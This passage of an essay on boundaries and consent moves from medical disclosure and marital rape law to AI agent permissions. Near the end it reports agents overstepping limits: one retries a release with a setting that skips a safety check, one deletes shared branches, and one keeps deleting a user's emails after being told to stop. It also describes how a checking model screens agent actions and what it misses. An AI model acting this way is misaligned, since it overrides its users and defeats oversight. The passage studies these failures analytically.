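The philosopher Ruiping Fan has given a reason to doubt that this advice is neutral. *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* (Fan, 1997) rejects the common view that all cultures share one abstract principle of autonomy and merely interpret it differently. In Fan's account of the East Asian principle, the patient and family decide as a unit. They seek a shared understanding of what is good for the patient, and they value harmonious dependence on one another. A doctor who asks the patient to choose between deciding alone and leaving the decision to the family has already treated the patient as the person with the final say.

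In a later essay, *Which Confucianism?* (2021), Fan says that the individual and the family both have moral authority on important matters, and that each holds a veto. He does not want families simply to overrule patients, and he presents this arrangement as a middle way between individual determination and domination by parents.

A double veto on surgery still protects patients who refuse it, because an operation needs the agreement of both the patient and the family. However, the family can prevent an operation that the patient wants. If the family can also veto a patient's refusal of treatment, the rule needs a default for disagreements, and the patient is protected only if that default is not to treat.

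The double veto works much less well for withholding a diagnosis. A woman can't veto a plan to keep her cancer secret if she doesn't know she has cancer, so in practice only her family has a veto. Her doctor could avoid this by asking her before the test whether she would want to be told. The doctor could ask every patient this, so that the question wouldn't suggest bad news, and could invite her family to be there when she answers.

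In *On Family Determination in Reconstructionist Confucianism*, Kwan (2021) disputes that Confucian teaching favours family determination. He thinks that harmony requires people with different moral personalities to coordinate peacefully, which they can do without reaching a family agreement. He also argues that family determination faces huge problems as a morality for modern society. His disagreement with Fan shows that Confucian scholars can be as divided over "the Confucian view" as Western scholars are over "the Western view".

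Other critics would keep the principle of respect for autonomy and make room for families within it. *Revisiting the Confucian Objections to Beauchamp and Childress' Principle of Respect* defends the version in a standard American textbook of medical ethics, arguing that doctors can specify it so that families can take part in decisions. *對自主的再思考* ("Rethinking Autonomy"), by a member of a hospital ethics committee in Taiwan, objects to choosing between the patient and the family. The committee reviews organ transplants from living donors and checks that nobody has obviously coerced or pressured the donor. The essay warns that giving families too much authority could expose patients to undue pressure and harm.

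That warning seems especially relevant to donors, because a relative who needs a kidney would also share in the family's decision. But Fan is right that asking the individual first isn't culturally neutral. The best defence of asking is that someone who wants her family to decide only has to answer one unwelcome question, whereas someone who wants to decide for herself may lose the chance if nobody asks.

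### Privacy without walls

The American psychologist Irwin Altman proposed in 1977 that every society regulates access to the self, but in different ways. Among the Tuareg of the Sahara, for example, men adjust their veils according to who is present. The Mehinaku of Brazil lived in shared houses around an open plaza and could see much of one another's lives, but they could be alone in hidden clearings outside the village.

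If Altman is right, a lack of walls doesn't mean that people don't want privacy. A household robot that treated a closed door as the only sign that someone wants privacy would work tolerably in a British house, but in a home where several people share a room, it might interrupt someone who had turned away from the others to be left alone. Contextual integrity also allows for such differences, because the norms it relies on are specific to each setting.

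Altman's thesis that people everywhere want to regulate access to themselves is hard to disprove, because one can point to veils in a society without doors and to reserved manners in a society without either. Even if the thesis is true, people may differ in how much access they want. Still, it suggests that a useful rule would protect people's control over access and let them show in their own way when they want to be left alone.

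### The argument from variation

The case against a short rule can now be stated in premises:

1. People in different cultures draw personal boundaries in different places, and disagree about who may open them.
2. A rule against violating boundaries has to fix where they are and who may open them.
3. A short rule has room for only one culture's answers.
4. So a short rule imposes one culture's boundaries on everyone else.

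The first premise is true, but for distance and touch, people within a country seem to differ much more than countries do. A rule that matched each country's average exactly would still fit many people there badly, so the problem would remain even if AI systems worked in only one country.

The second premise is mostly false when applied to where boundaries are. "Don't enter a home without the occupant's permission" is a short rule that works for a tent, a flat and a house without doors. It stays short because visitors have to find out for themselves what counts as a home and how people give permission, much as drivers told to "obey the speed limit" have to find out what the limit is.

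Pointing to local customs works less well for deciding who may give permission to cross a boundary. The rule about homes requires "the occupant's permission", and a family that regards the grandfather's word as final could object to that. A medical rule likewise has to specify whether the patient, the family or both must consent. This is a much narrower choice than a complete list of customs, but a designer who requires the individual's consent still sides with cultures that leave the decision to the individual.

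### A common core with local settings

The most natural reply to the argument is to divide the rule into two levels. A core shared by every AI system would prohibit boundary crossings that almost every culture condemns, such as killing and maiming innocent people. Local settings would cover the rest, including greetings, personal distance and what to tell relatives.

In a comment on Dalrymple's dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a reader guessed that boundaries which need no local choice may be enough for everything to do with preserving life, which supports this division. But the reader also asked whether euthanasia must always violate a boundary if bodily boundaries depend on the continuation of life. Some countries allow doctors to end the life of a patient who asks for it, and others treat this as murder. Similarly, some parents consider circumcising a baby boy a religious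 duty, while some critics call it mutilation.

These cases don't ruin the core as long as it only limits what AI systems do themselves. A surgical robot that refuses to perform euthanasia or circumcision may inconvenience people, especially if human surgeons become rare, but it doesn't impose a view on them, because they are still free to find a human doctor. A system that defended boundaries against everyone would stop the human doctor too, and so force one culture's answer on another. The two-level reply therefore works much better when the core only restrains AI systems than when it requires them to defend boundaries.

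A more basic problem with the local settings is deciding what counts as local. All four groups in Blackhall's survey lived in Los Angeles County, so no single setting for the area would have suited all of them. Using each patient's ethnicity instead would have been little better, and many people would find it insulting. The settings have to be defaults that each person can change, and the system has to ask about anything important.

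Having the system start from the strictest setting found in any culture and letting people relax it works for touch, since someone who wants a hug can say so. Even so, a guest who refuses every handshake until he has explicit permission may offend his hosts. The approach doesn't work for a diagnosis, because neither telling nor withholding is the stricter option. Telling a woman about her cancer crosses a line if she didn't want to know, but keeping it from her wrongs her if she did.

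Language models could supply the defaults, since they learn from text written by people in many countries. But tests of a model's knowledge of local norms should check more than the typical answer for each country. A model could get every national average right and still predict individuals poorly, for the same reason that ethnicity was of so little use to the doctor. Its knowledge would be more useful for deciding how to ask, including whether to offer a hand or bow, and whether a patient would expect her son to be in the room. Sun and colleagues found more variation between societies in greetings, which they think may be because greetings communicate things like status and knowledge of social norms.

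There also has to be a limit on what the local settings can change. In some places, custom lets a husband or father consent on behalf of an adult woman. It seems clearly better not to let a local setting adopt this custom, because she would lose the rule's protection where she most needs it. The core then has to include a claim about who may consent, which some communities will reject. A woman who wants her father to decide can still tell the system so, ideally in private.

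### Borrowing the local law

Designers could also take the local settings from the law, as the same reader suggested. Laws are public and written by people outside the AI company, so using them is less like imposing the designers' own culture. The law would also provide settings for property, medical records and the age of consent without any new theory.

However, the law barely covers many of the differences that researchers have measured. For example, no statute sets how many centimetres away a stranger must stand in conversation. Where laws do exist, they may reflect the views of whoever holds power. Some countries still do not treat rape within marriage as a crime, so an AI system that copied their law would not recognise it as a violation. A government could also remove a group's protection by changing a statute, and every AI system in the country would then stop protecting that group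 too.

The law is safer as a source of extra restrictions than of permissions. A system could obey a country's strict rules about medical records, but keep its core protections even where the law is weaker. If a woman in Seoul asks an assistant run by an American company about her brother in Berlin, however, three countries' laws might apply to his medical history. The assistant could usually follow the strictest, but a law that requires disclosure could conflict with one that forbids it.

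### A natural meeting point

Critch conjectures that very different agents could find common ground in respect for boundaries, which offers a more hopeful answer to the argument from variation. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he suggests that this respect may be a "Schelling" concept. The term comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating. Two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station because each expects the other to think of it. Critch suspects that someone could prove a theorem showing that respect for boundaries works in a similar way.

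The evidence on touch supports part of the conjecture. Sun and colleagues found the same link between valuing someone and accepting contact with them in all 61 societies, as one would expect if boundaries weren't arbitrary. But that link depends on how much one person values another, which Critch's formulas don't measure. The societies may also resemble each other because people everywhere have similar bodies and catch similar diseases. AI systems don't have human bodies or catch human diseases, so the resemblance is weak evidence that they would arrive at the same norms.

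Critch's claim that standard protocols tend to emerge within a colony is also compatible with each colony having a different protocol. Every country has a rule about which side of the road to drive on, but the British and French rules differ. Likewise, people everywhere might agree that surgeons should get permission before operating, while Fan and an American hospital disagree about whose permission they need. A theorem showing that respect for boundaries emerges almost everywhere would support the general requirement to get permission, but it wouldn't determine whether a doctor should speak to the patient or her son first.

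## Changes over time

*Promoting patient participation in the cancer consultation* reports that 90% of the 219 American physicians Oken surveyed in 1961 preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. For *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979), Novack, Plumer and colleagues sent the same questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital, and 97% of the 264 who replied preferred to tell patients. A short rule that suits people when its designers write it may therefore not suit them twenty years later.

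The two surveys asked different kinds of doctors, and most of the second group didn't reply. But even if everyone who didn't reply had preferred not to tell, about 37% of the staff would still have preferred to tell, compared with about 10% of the doctors who answered in 1961.

### Doctors who changed their minds

Doctors withheld cancer diagnoses because they thought the truth would harm patients. In a 1950s radio series for doctors, the New York surgeon Harold Sage asked, "Is the truth a necessity?" According to WNYC's *The Approach to the Cancer Patient and His Family*, he thought the answer depended on the patient's personality, education, age and faith.

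The public mostly disagreed with the doctors. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* describes surveys for the American Cancer Society in 1948, 1955 and 1962, which asked whether people with cancer should be told they have it. Each time, between 60% and 64% gave a clear yes. An AI system built in 1961 to follow the norms of the time would have behaved differently depending on whether its builders asked doctors or the public.

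Novack's team didn't think the doctors of 1979 had simply learned more than those in the earlier survey. Both groups had relied mainly on their clinical experience, yet they reached opposite policies, and the later group thought research was less likely to sway them. *Promoting patient participation* lists four proposed explanations for the change: fear of lawsuits, new guidelines, better treatments and public support for patients' rights. Some of these are better reasons than others for telling a patient what is wrong with her. She needs to know if a new treatment gives her a decision to make, but a doctor's fear of a lawsuit doesn't show that telling her is right.

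Attitudes may change further. In *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, a study from an Islamic cultural context, 99.3% of healthcare providers wanted patients to know their diagnosis, a larger share than among patients themselves. But only 6.7% of providers supported telling a patient that her prognosis was poor, compared with 36.3% of patients.

A medical assistant built to follow the 1961 policy of hiding diagnoses would have kept doing so long after most American doctors had stopped. The 1979 policy of disclosing them would suit more people, but it would still force bad news on those who didn't want it. Asking each patient before the test whether she wants to know would have worked in both years, even if patients' answers had changed.

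### A consent that a wife could not withdraw

In a book published in 1736, the English judge Matthew Hale wrote that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. He claimed that by marrying, she had given a consent "which she cannot retract". No reported case examined this claim for over 150 years, but lawyers generally accepted it as the law, as Lord Keith explained in the House of Lords case *R v R* (1991).

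The woman in the case had left her husband in October 1989 and gone to live with her parents. Three weeks later, while her parents were out, he forced his way into the house, tried to have sex with her against her will and squeezed her neck with both hands. His lawyers argued that the law did not recognise rape by a husband. All five judges disagreed. Keith said that marriage was now a partnership of equals, and that any reasonable person would reject the idea that a wife permanently consents to sex, whatever her health or feelings.

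The decision gave wives a protection that other women already had. It didn't require a new theory of consent, because what Hale described had never been consent in the ordinary sense. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of C.R. v. the United Kingdom* (1995) reports the view of the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England, that it was artificial to say a wife had agreed to this term of marriage, because couples can't choose the legal terms. As early as 1888, a judge had said that she was merely submitting to an obligation the law imposed on her.

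If designers in 1960 had told an AI system to defend people against rape as the law then defined it, the system would not have defended a victim against her husband, because the law exempted husbands. Unless someone had changed the rule, the same would be true today.

A rule against "sex without consent" might have done better, depending on how the system interpreted it. An Act of 1976 defined rape as "unlawful" intercourse with a woman who does not consent, and some judges took "unlawful" to mean outside marriage. In 1991 the House of Lords decided that the word added nothing. Parliament did not remove it until 1994, so the ruling changed the law's interpretation while its text stayed the same. It is therefore less dangerous to make a rule's wording permanent than to make its interpretation permanent. But if a machine can reinterpret its own rules, nobody can be sure what it will do.

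### Relaxed customs and lost protections

People sometimes become open about things they used to keep private. WNYC observes that people now tend to speak openly about cancer, whereas *Telling the patient* (1995) reports that British doctors in 1960 still called a cancer a lump. A fixed rule works fairly well despite this kind of change. An assistant that still avoided the word "cancer" would be irritating, but its users could tell it to stop. Following the new custom too closely would be worse, because a patient may want to keep her own diagnosis private even if most people talk freely about theirs.

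Governments can also remove protections that people still want. *Marital rape still legal in most of South Asia* (2026) reports that under a new penal code Afghanistan introduced in January 2026, prosecutors can charge a husband who beats his wife only if the beating causes a broken bone, a visible wound or another serious injury. The maximum sentence under the code is 15 days in prison. Pakistan abolished its marital rape exemption in 2006, but Outlook India's *Millions Of Women Across South Asia Still Lack Marital Rape Safeguards* says that a recent high court ruling restored broad protection for husbands.

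From January 2026, an AI system that followed local law would have given Afghan wives less protection, while one with fixed rules that already protected wives would have protected them as much as before.

### How a rule could keep up

Designers could make a small core of prohibitions permanent and leave everything else open to change. This would have left doctors free to change their minds about disclosure. The objection is that designers have to choose the core using the moral views of their own time. In 1984, a committee of experts on English criminal law recommended keeping husbands' immunity from prosecution for raping their wives, with one new exception. A core written by that committee would probably have left wives out.

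Designers could instead tie the rule to the law, so that it changes whenever the law does. This would have removed the English exemption in 1991 without a rewrite. But the law can be slow to change. In *SC To Begin Final Hearing Of Pleas On Marital Rape In December*, Saxena (2026) reports that when India replaced its penal code in 2023, the new code kept the marital rape exemption from 1860. India's Supreme Court planned to begin final hearings on the exemption in December 2026, but the government argued that the decision belonged to the legislature.

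The law can also be unclear while it is changing. On 5 November 1990, one English judge ruled that husbands had no immunity from prosecution for raping their wives. Fifteen days later, another ruled that they did, apart from some established exceptions. An AI system meant to follow English law that month would have had to choose between the two rulings.

A good reason for the criminal law to change slowly is that people should be able to know what is a crime before they act. The husband in *R v R* complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the English courts had punished him for something that was legal when he did it. The Court rejected his complaint because English judges had been adding exceptions to the immunity since 1949, so its end was reasonably foreseeable. According to The Tribune's *Marital rape*, the Indian judges similarly wanted to interpret the constitution in a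 way that did not "spring a surprise on our citizens".

This reason applies much less to rules that only restrain machines. Tightening an AI system's rules overnight doesn't put anyone at risk of prison, so its designers needn't wait for the law. But if the system also enforces boundaries against people, those people need fair warning.

A third option is to build in a procedure for revising the rule. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), which proposes that AI systems enforce a short code in future space colonies, explains why such a procedure is hard to design. A code that covers too much and is too hard to update may prevent moral progress, but people who want to do harm will find ways around a code that covers too little and will change one that is too easy to update.

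One compromise would be to make protections easy to add but hard to remove. That would have allowed the English reform and made the Afghan one harder to pass. But people disagree about what counts as a protection. Sage thought he was protecting patients when he withheld the truth, and opponents of reform in South Asia say that criminalising marital rape would expose men to false accusations. It would help to count a change as a protection only if it gives people more control over what others do to them. Allowing a wife to refuse sex passes this test and doesn't reduce her husband's control over his own body. Letting patients decide whether to hear a diagnosis also passes, but requiring doctors to tell every patient doesn't.

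### The Milky Way for parts of Canada

A revision procedure matters most when the rule would otherwise bind people who had no say in it. Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, discusses an extreme case in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025). Neyman proposes that leading countries build an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system far more capable than humans, with the limited job of keeping world peace. The system, named after Nozick's night-watchman state, would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the creation of rival superintelligences that might stop it, but it would leave ordinary murders to the police. Neyman later learned that Dalrymple and the engineer Eric Drexler had considered a very similar idea in 2022.

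Neyman also wants the system to prevent countries from claiming parts of space too early. He imagines a treaty from 1700 in which England gave the world's other major powers parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way apart from the Earth. He thinks people today should consider this treaty illegitimate because the powers of 1700 don't speak for people alive now or in the future. They also didn't understand how much they were giving up, so their consent wasn't informed.

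The second reason is like the one that made Nadine Montgomery's consent inadequate, and it could have released even the treaty's signatories. The first reason goes further, since it would apply even if they had known exactly how many stars they were trading. But it may apply too broadly. Nobody alive today agreed to the United States Constitution when it was written, and most people don't think this makes it illegitimate. One difference is that Americans can amend their constitution, whereas the treaty would give away the galaxy permanently. So perhaps an earlier generation can legitimately make rules for later ones if it leaves them a realistic way to change the rules.

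A commenter replied that nobody needs a superintelligence to cancel such a treaty, because people today would ignore it. Spain and Portugal repeatedly renegotiated the Treaty of Tordesillas, their 1494 agreement to divide newly discovered lands, and other countries almost completely ignored it. This is a good point about treaties that only people enforce, since old agreements often lose their force because nobody is willing to fight for them. But a superintelligence could go on enforcing an agreement for centuries after everyone had stopped believing in it, so people would lose this informal way of escaping their ancestors' mistakes.

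### Who may amend the rule?

Neyman's system would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, unless they followed a procedure agreed before anyone switched it on. He suggests that changing its duties or retiring it should require a consensus of the world's major powers. The procedure shouldn't name the United States or China, because they may not be important in 100 years. For unclear cases, he suggests a panel that works like a court, or telling the system to work out a fair bargain between the powers, weighted by each one's power.

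Requiring consensus makes it hard for one country to take over the system, but it also lets any major power block an improvement. The people who most need a rule to change often have little power. Englishwomen could not vote for Parliament in 1736, so a bargain in proportion to power would hardly have counted their objections to Hale. Even in 1976, when women had been voting for decades, a proposal in Parliament to abolish the marital immunity was withdrawn without a vote. The change came through a criminal trial, when judges had to examine the rule to decide one woman's case. A revision procedure should therefore let individuals challenge a rule, and not leave all changes to governments.

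Changing moral views can matter even to a system that only keeps the peace, because violence is hard to define. One commenter who made this point asked whether trespassing or squatting would count, and what the system should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. The definition of rape in English law has changed, and a future generation may similarly disagree with ours about what counts as an attack.

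Another commenter worried that one country could use a superintelligence to disrupt another country's culture through propaganda, without military force. Neyman's system could try to prevent this, but it would have to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence. The commenter thought this distinction was more ambiguous than the system's other duties, and that a slightly wrong definition might carry a greater risk of lock-in.

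If the definition is too strict, it could block campaigns that change people's minds. Some opponents of criminalising marital rape say that doing so would undermine religious and cultural values, and a system that accepted their view might treat the campaign for reform as an attack on their culture. But an AI system could exploit a definition that is too loose by talking people into voting away their own protections, and the amendment would look legitimate.

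Waiting periods might reduce the second danger without requiring a definition of illegitimate influence. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded within ten months. If an amendment needed two votes a year apart, the effect of a single burst of persuasion before the first vote would probably have worn off by the second. A waiting period wouldn't stop an AI system that talked to voters every day.

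## Consent asked by software: notices, prompts and the tasks of AI agents

AI systems could, it seems, resolve many of the hard cases so far by asking first. A care robot can ask before it touches anyone, and a medical assistant can ask before a test whether the patient wants the result. Each question is reasonable, but someone who uses several such systems might face hundreds a day. Software companies have been asking for permission on this scale for years, with discouraging results.

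### Terms that nobody reads

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. At an ordinary reading speed, its privacy policy would have taken about half an hour to read and its terms of service about 16 minutes. Most participants (74%) skipped the privacy policy with a "quick join" button, and on average they spent 51 seconds on the terms. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and to take the user's first-born child as payment. Of the participants, 93% agreed to the terms and 98% missed these clauses. In their later study, *Older Adults and 'The Biggest Lie on the Internet'*, 83.4% of participants accepted terms that required them to provide a kidney or another "redundant organ".

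Nobody thinks NameDrop could have enforced the clause about handing over a child. If O'Neill is right that people consent to descriptions, the participants probably consented to "the usual terms for a social network", which don't include that clause. Agreeing on this basis is fairly sensible when reading everything would take 45 minutes. But ordinary users don't know whether the usual terms include sharing data with employers, so custom protects them much less from bad terms like that than from absurd ones.

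### Cookie banners

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, sets a high standard for consent on paper. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", pre-ticked boxes don't count, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 consent pop-ups from popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal requirements based on European law.

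The researchers also tested eight common designs on 40 people. Removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. They cite an experiment by Utz and colleagues in which acceptance rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the options were already selected. If people's answers change with the layout, a yes is poor evidence of what they have decided.

Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, checked archived copies of 11,364 websites in 30 countries, mainly to see whether cookie banners that needed a "reject" button had one. Compliance on this measure rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024, and was higher in countries whose regulators gave more guidance and took more action. The study's software missed many banners, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

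Refusing is still harder than accepting. In *Nobody should control the end user* (2025), a survey of Indian internet users, half said the "reject" button was hard to find, while 21% said this of the "accept" button. If a banner offered no way to refuse, 46% said they would accept and 30% said they would leave the site. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of about 1,000 internet users, 76% of whom found cookie banners annoying. In that survey, 24% said they accepted all cookies, 21% that they rejected them all and 33% that they customised their choices, though people may overstate the effort they make.

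Even a clear refusal may not stop a site from collecting data. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) cites research showing that many sites keep collecting data after users refuse. A better definition of consent wouldn't fix this, because the user has said no and the site has recorded the answer.

### Three ways to give an agent permission

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by editing files, sending emails or buying things. A mistaken yes can therefore have worse consequences than a mistaken yes to a cookie. Users give agents permission in three main ways, which many products combine:

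- They approve each action. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally worked like this. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it asked before every file change and every command.
- They set a standing rule for a class of actions, such as "always allow reading files" or "never spend money".
- They describe a task, and the agent, or a second AI model that checks it, infers what the task permits.

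*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of deciding which of an AI assistant's actions go ahead. The participants were 113 Americans who did not work in software, and each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of these, while the other seven went beyond the goals, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the user. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

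| Form of permission | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent, including setting rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approving each action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Review by a model | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Standing rules did worst, though they did not differ significantly from review by a model after correction for multiple comparisons. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they mostly postponed the decision. When the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

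Blocking fewer of these actions isn't necessarily bad. The assistant asked 31 people in the third group about phoning the airport to confirm the flight, and all of them said yes. The task didn't require the call, but someone who understands the question and says yes has consented. But people may not really have been deciding. The assistant ended up reading private messages for 19 of 35 people in the third group, compared with 12 of 34 in the first, although everyone saw the same description of the action. As with cookie banners, people's answers may depend partly on how the software asks.

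### Consent fatigue

Consent fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to permission requests as their number grows. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

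According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Most of the actions are probably safe, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. Some may want a different design, but a plan also explains what the agent is trying to do and appears much less often than a permission prompt. Asking users to approve a plan may therefore be more useful than asking them to approve many individual commands.

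The best evidence of fatigue is an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less reason to be careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and the company was making a case for its own product. But neither limitation explains why the refusal rate was lower later in the session.

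By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had already written a standing rule to allow some commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any code in a particular programming language, which is practically permission to do anything.

Anthropic responded by making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans for individuals and teams from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. In this mode, a second model, instead of the user, checks potentially harmful actions. If it blocks one, the agent has to find a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. Auto mode also suspends standing rules that would allow almost any action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment.

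### What a task permits

The checking model has to work out the scope of the user's consent. Anthropic instructs it to treat whatever the agent decides by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence what it approves. It also doesn't see the web pages and files that the agent reads, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them, and only the user can give permission.

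In one example based on a real incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development) in a software project. The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Like Critch's electrician, the agent took a step that served the job but that nobody had clearly allowed.

The checking model missed about nine (17%) of the 52 real actions that Anthropic tested it on, all of which had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as covered by the user's consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history, or treat one earlier approval as approval of something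 similar. Alder Hey made the same mistake when it treated permission to remove tissue as permission to remove organs.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. They want users to be able to reject a whole approach instead of a single action. Otherwise, an agent denied permission to delete a file with one command might try another.

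Some researchers want software to learn what a user would permit. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied how about 200 Americans made such decisions, to help automate them. This resembles the preference predictors for unconscious patients, except that the user is usually available to answer, so predictions seem more useful for deciding which questions to ask than for answering them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a system that leaves more to the user, who types a limit in ordinary language for the system to enforce while the agent works. The study had only 16 participants, but a limit that someone writes down is probably better evidence of their will than a click on one of many prompts.

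### Developers' rules and people nobody asked

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, generally favours good judgement over strict rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. It describes helpfulness as care for people's "deep interests and intentions" rather than simply following instructions. This should help Claude understand vague requests, but it also risks excusing action without consent, since the surgeon in *Mohr* could have said that operating on the left ear served his patient's deep interests. The constitution limits this risk by prioritising human oversight, which includes not undermining people with the proper authority when they tell Claude to stop.

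OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that determines whose instructions prevail in a conflict. When instructions leave gaps, an agent should fill in the details but carefully control its real-world side effects. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec also lists "staying within bounds" as a way to reduce the impact of the model's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025).

Controlling side effects helps protect third parties, who have agreed to nothing. The constitution protects them differently, through its guidance that Claude should balance helping users against avoiding broader harms and should generally rank ethics above helpfulness. A user's consent is therefore not always enough, which seems right because users can waive only their own claims. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user of a shared computer system told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent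 picked the job with the most similar name. That job could have belonged to a colleague, whose work the user had no right to cancel.

An agent can often check who owns a job or a file, but interests other than ownership are harder to protect. When Yan's participants let the assistant read private messages, they also decided for the people who had written them. Senders know that a recipient may show a message to a friend, but there is no settled custom about showing it to an AI system.

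### Misunderstanding a limit and ignoring it

The agent that deleted the wrong branches may have misunderstood the request. In another of Anthropic's examples, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing software, so the agent tried again with a setting that skipped the check. A misunderstanding seems unlikely in that case. Yan describes an agent that began deleting messages from the inbox of its user, a safety researcher, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. It continued when she told it to stop.

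If a company tests a new agent and finds that it doesn't reliably stay within the scope its users authorised, the behaviour alone often doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood its limits or ignored them.

When an agent goes too far, the problem lies in how consent was specified only if the agent misunderstood what the user permitted. One way to check is to give another model the user's messages and the proposed action, and ask whether the user permitted it. Auto mode does roughly this. It used the user's words and a list of just over twenty kinds of dangerous action, and caught about 43 of the 52 actions that had gone too far. In most of these cases, then, the limits were clear enough for a model to apply, and the agent had overstepped them anyway. The test is imperfect because the checking model is instructed to be cautious, while the agent is instructed to finish the job.

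Clearer wording might have prevented some of the other nine, but it won't stop an agent that understands a limit and ignores it. That requires controls outside the agent, such as withholding an account password or blocking deletion of a folder. These controls also work when an agent misunderstands, but only for limits that a computer can enforce. A designer can lock an agent out of someone's email, but if the agent needs the email for its work, a lock can't make it ignore unrelated messages.

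## Can consent be specified without a full model of human values?

The model that checks Claude Code's actions recognised most of the cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user permitted. But it had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people want and why. Critch and Dalrymple hoped that boundaries would let a system manage with far less. Once the rule has an exception for consent, the argument for this hope goes as follows:

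1. To keep people safe, an AI system only has to avoid crossing their boundaries without consent.
2. It can identify crossings without knowing what anyone values.
3. It can recognise consent from public signs, such as a spoken yes or a signature, and a few checks.
4. So it can keep people safe, while allowing surgery and forbidding assault, without knowing everything that people value.

To tell surgery from assault, a system only has to identify boundary crossings and recognise consent. If it can do both, a rule against unconsented crossings will be short and clear, but people will need other protection as well if those crossings aren't the only danger.

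### Hurting Steve without touching him

A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* describes such a danger in a story where Bob wants to hurt Steve, whom he knew before anyone built an AI system that enforces boundaries. Bob remembers what Steve cares about, so he creates minds that Steve would care about and makes them suffer, without ever telling Steve. Nothing in Steve's body or mind changes, and Bob uses only his own memories, so Critch's infiltration and exfiltration would both be zero for Steve.

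The suffering minds have boundaries too, so a rule that protected them could stop Bob, depending on its wording. Dalrymple's favourite target for an AI system was to defend the boundaries of "existing sentient beings", and these minds don't exist when Bob makes his plan. Designers could delete "existing", but Bob could still hurt Steve by buying the woodland where Steve scattered his parents' ashes and cutting it down.

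The commenter accepts that people can patch such holes, but doubts that patches would protect Steve from a clever AI trying to hurt him, because the AI would find holes that no human could. The commenter compares relying on patches to trying to keep an AI in a box by fixing only the security holes that humans can find.

This seems right, but the problem applies to any rule that people write, including a very long description of human values. The commenter concludes that designers should build an AI that doesn't want to hurt Steve in the first place, and that boundaries may still help against other dangers. The commenter worries specifically about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further, because a few fanatics who believe that heretics deserve eternal torture could dominate the result. To prevent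 this, each person would get meaningful influence over which preferences about that person the AI adopts.

That would extend consent from what an AI does to Steve to what it wants for him. It would deal with a fanatic's wish to torture Steve, because that wish is clearly about Steve. But many wishes are about several people. If a mother wants her two sons to live near each other and only one likes the idea, it is unclear whose influence should count.

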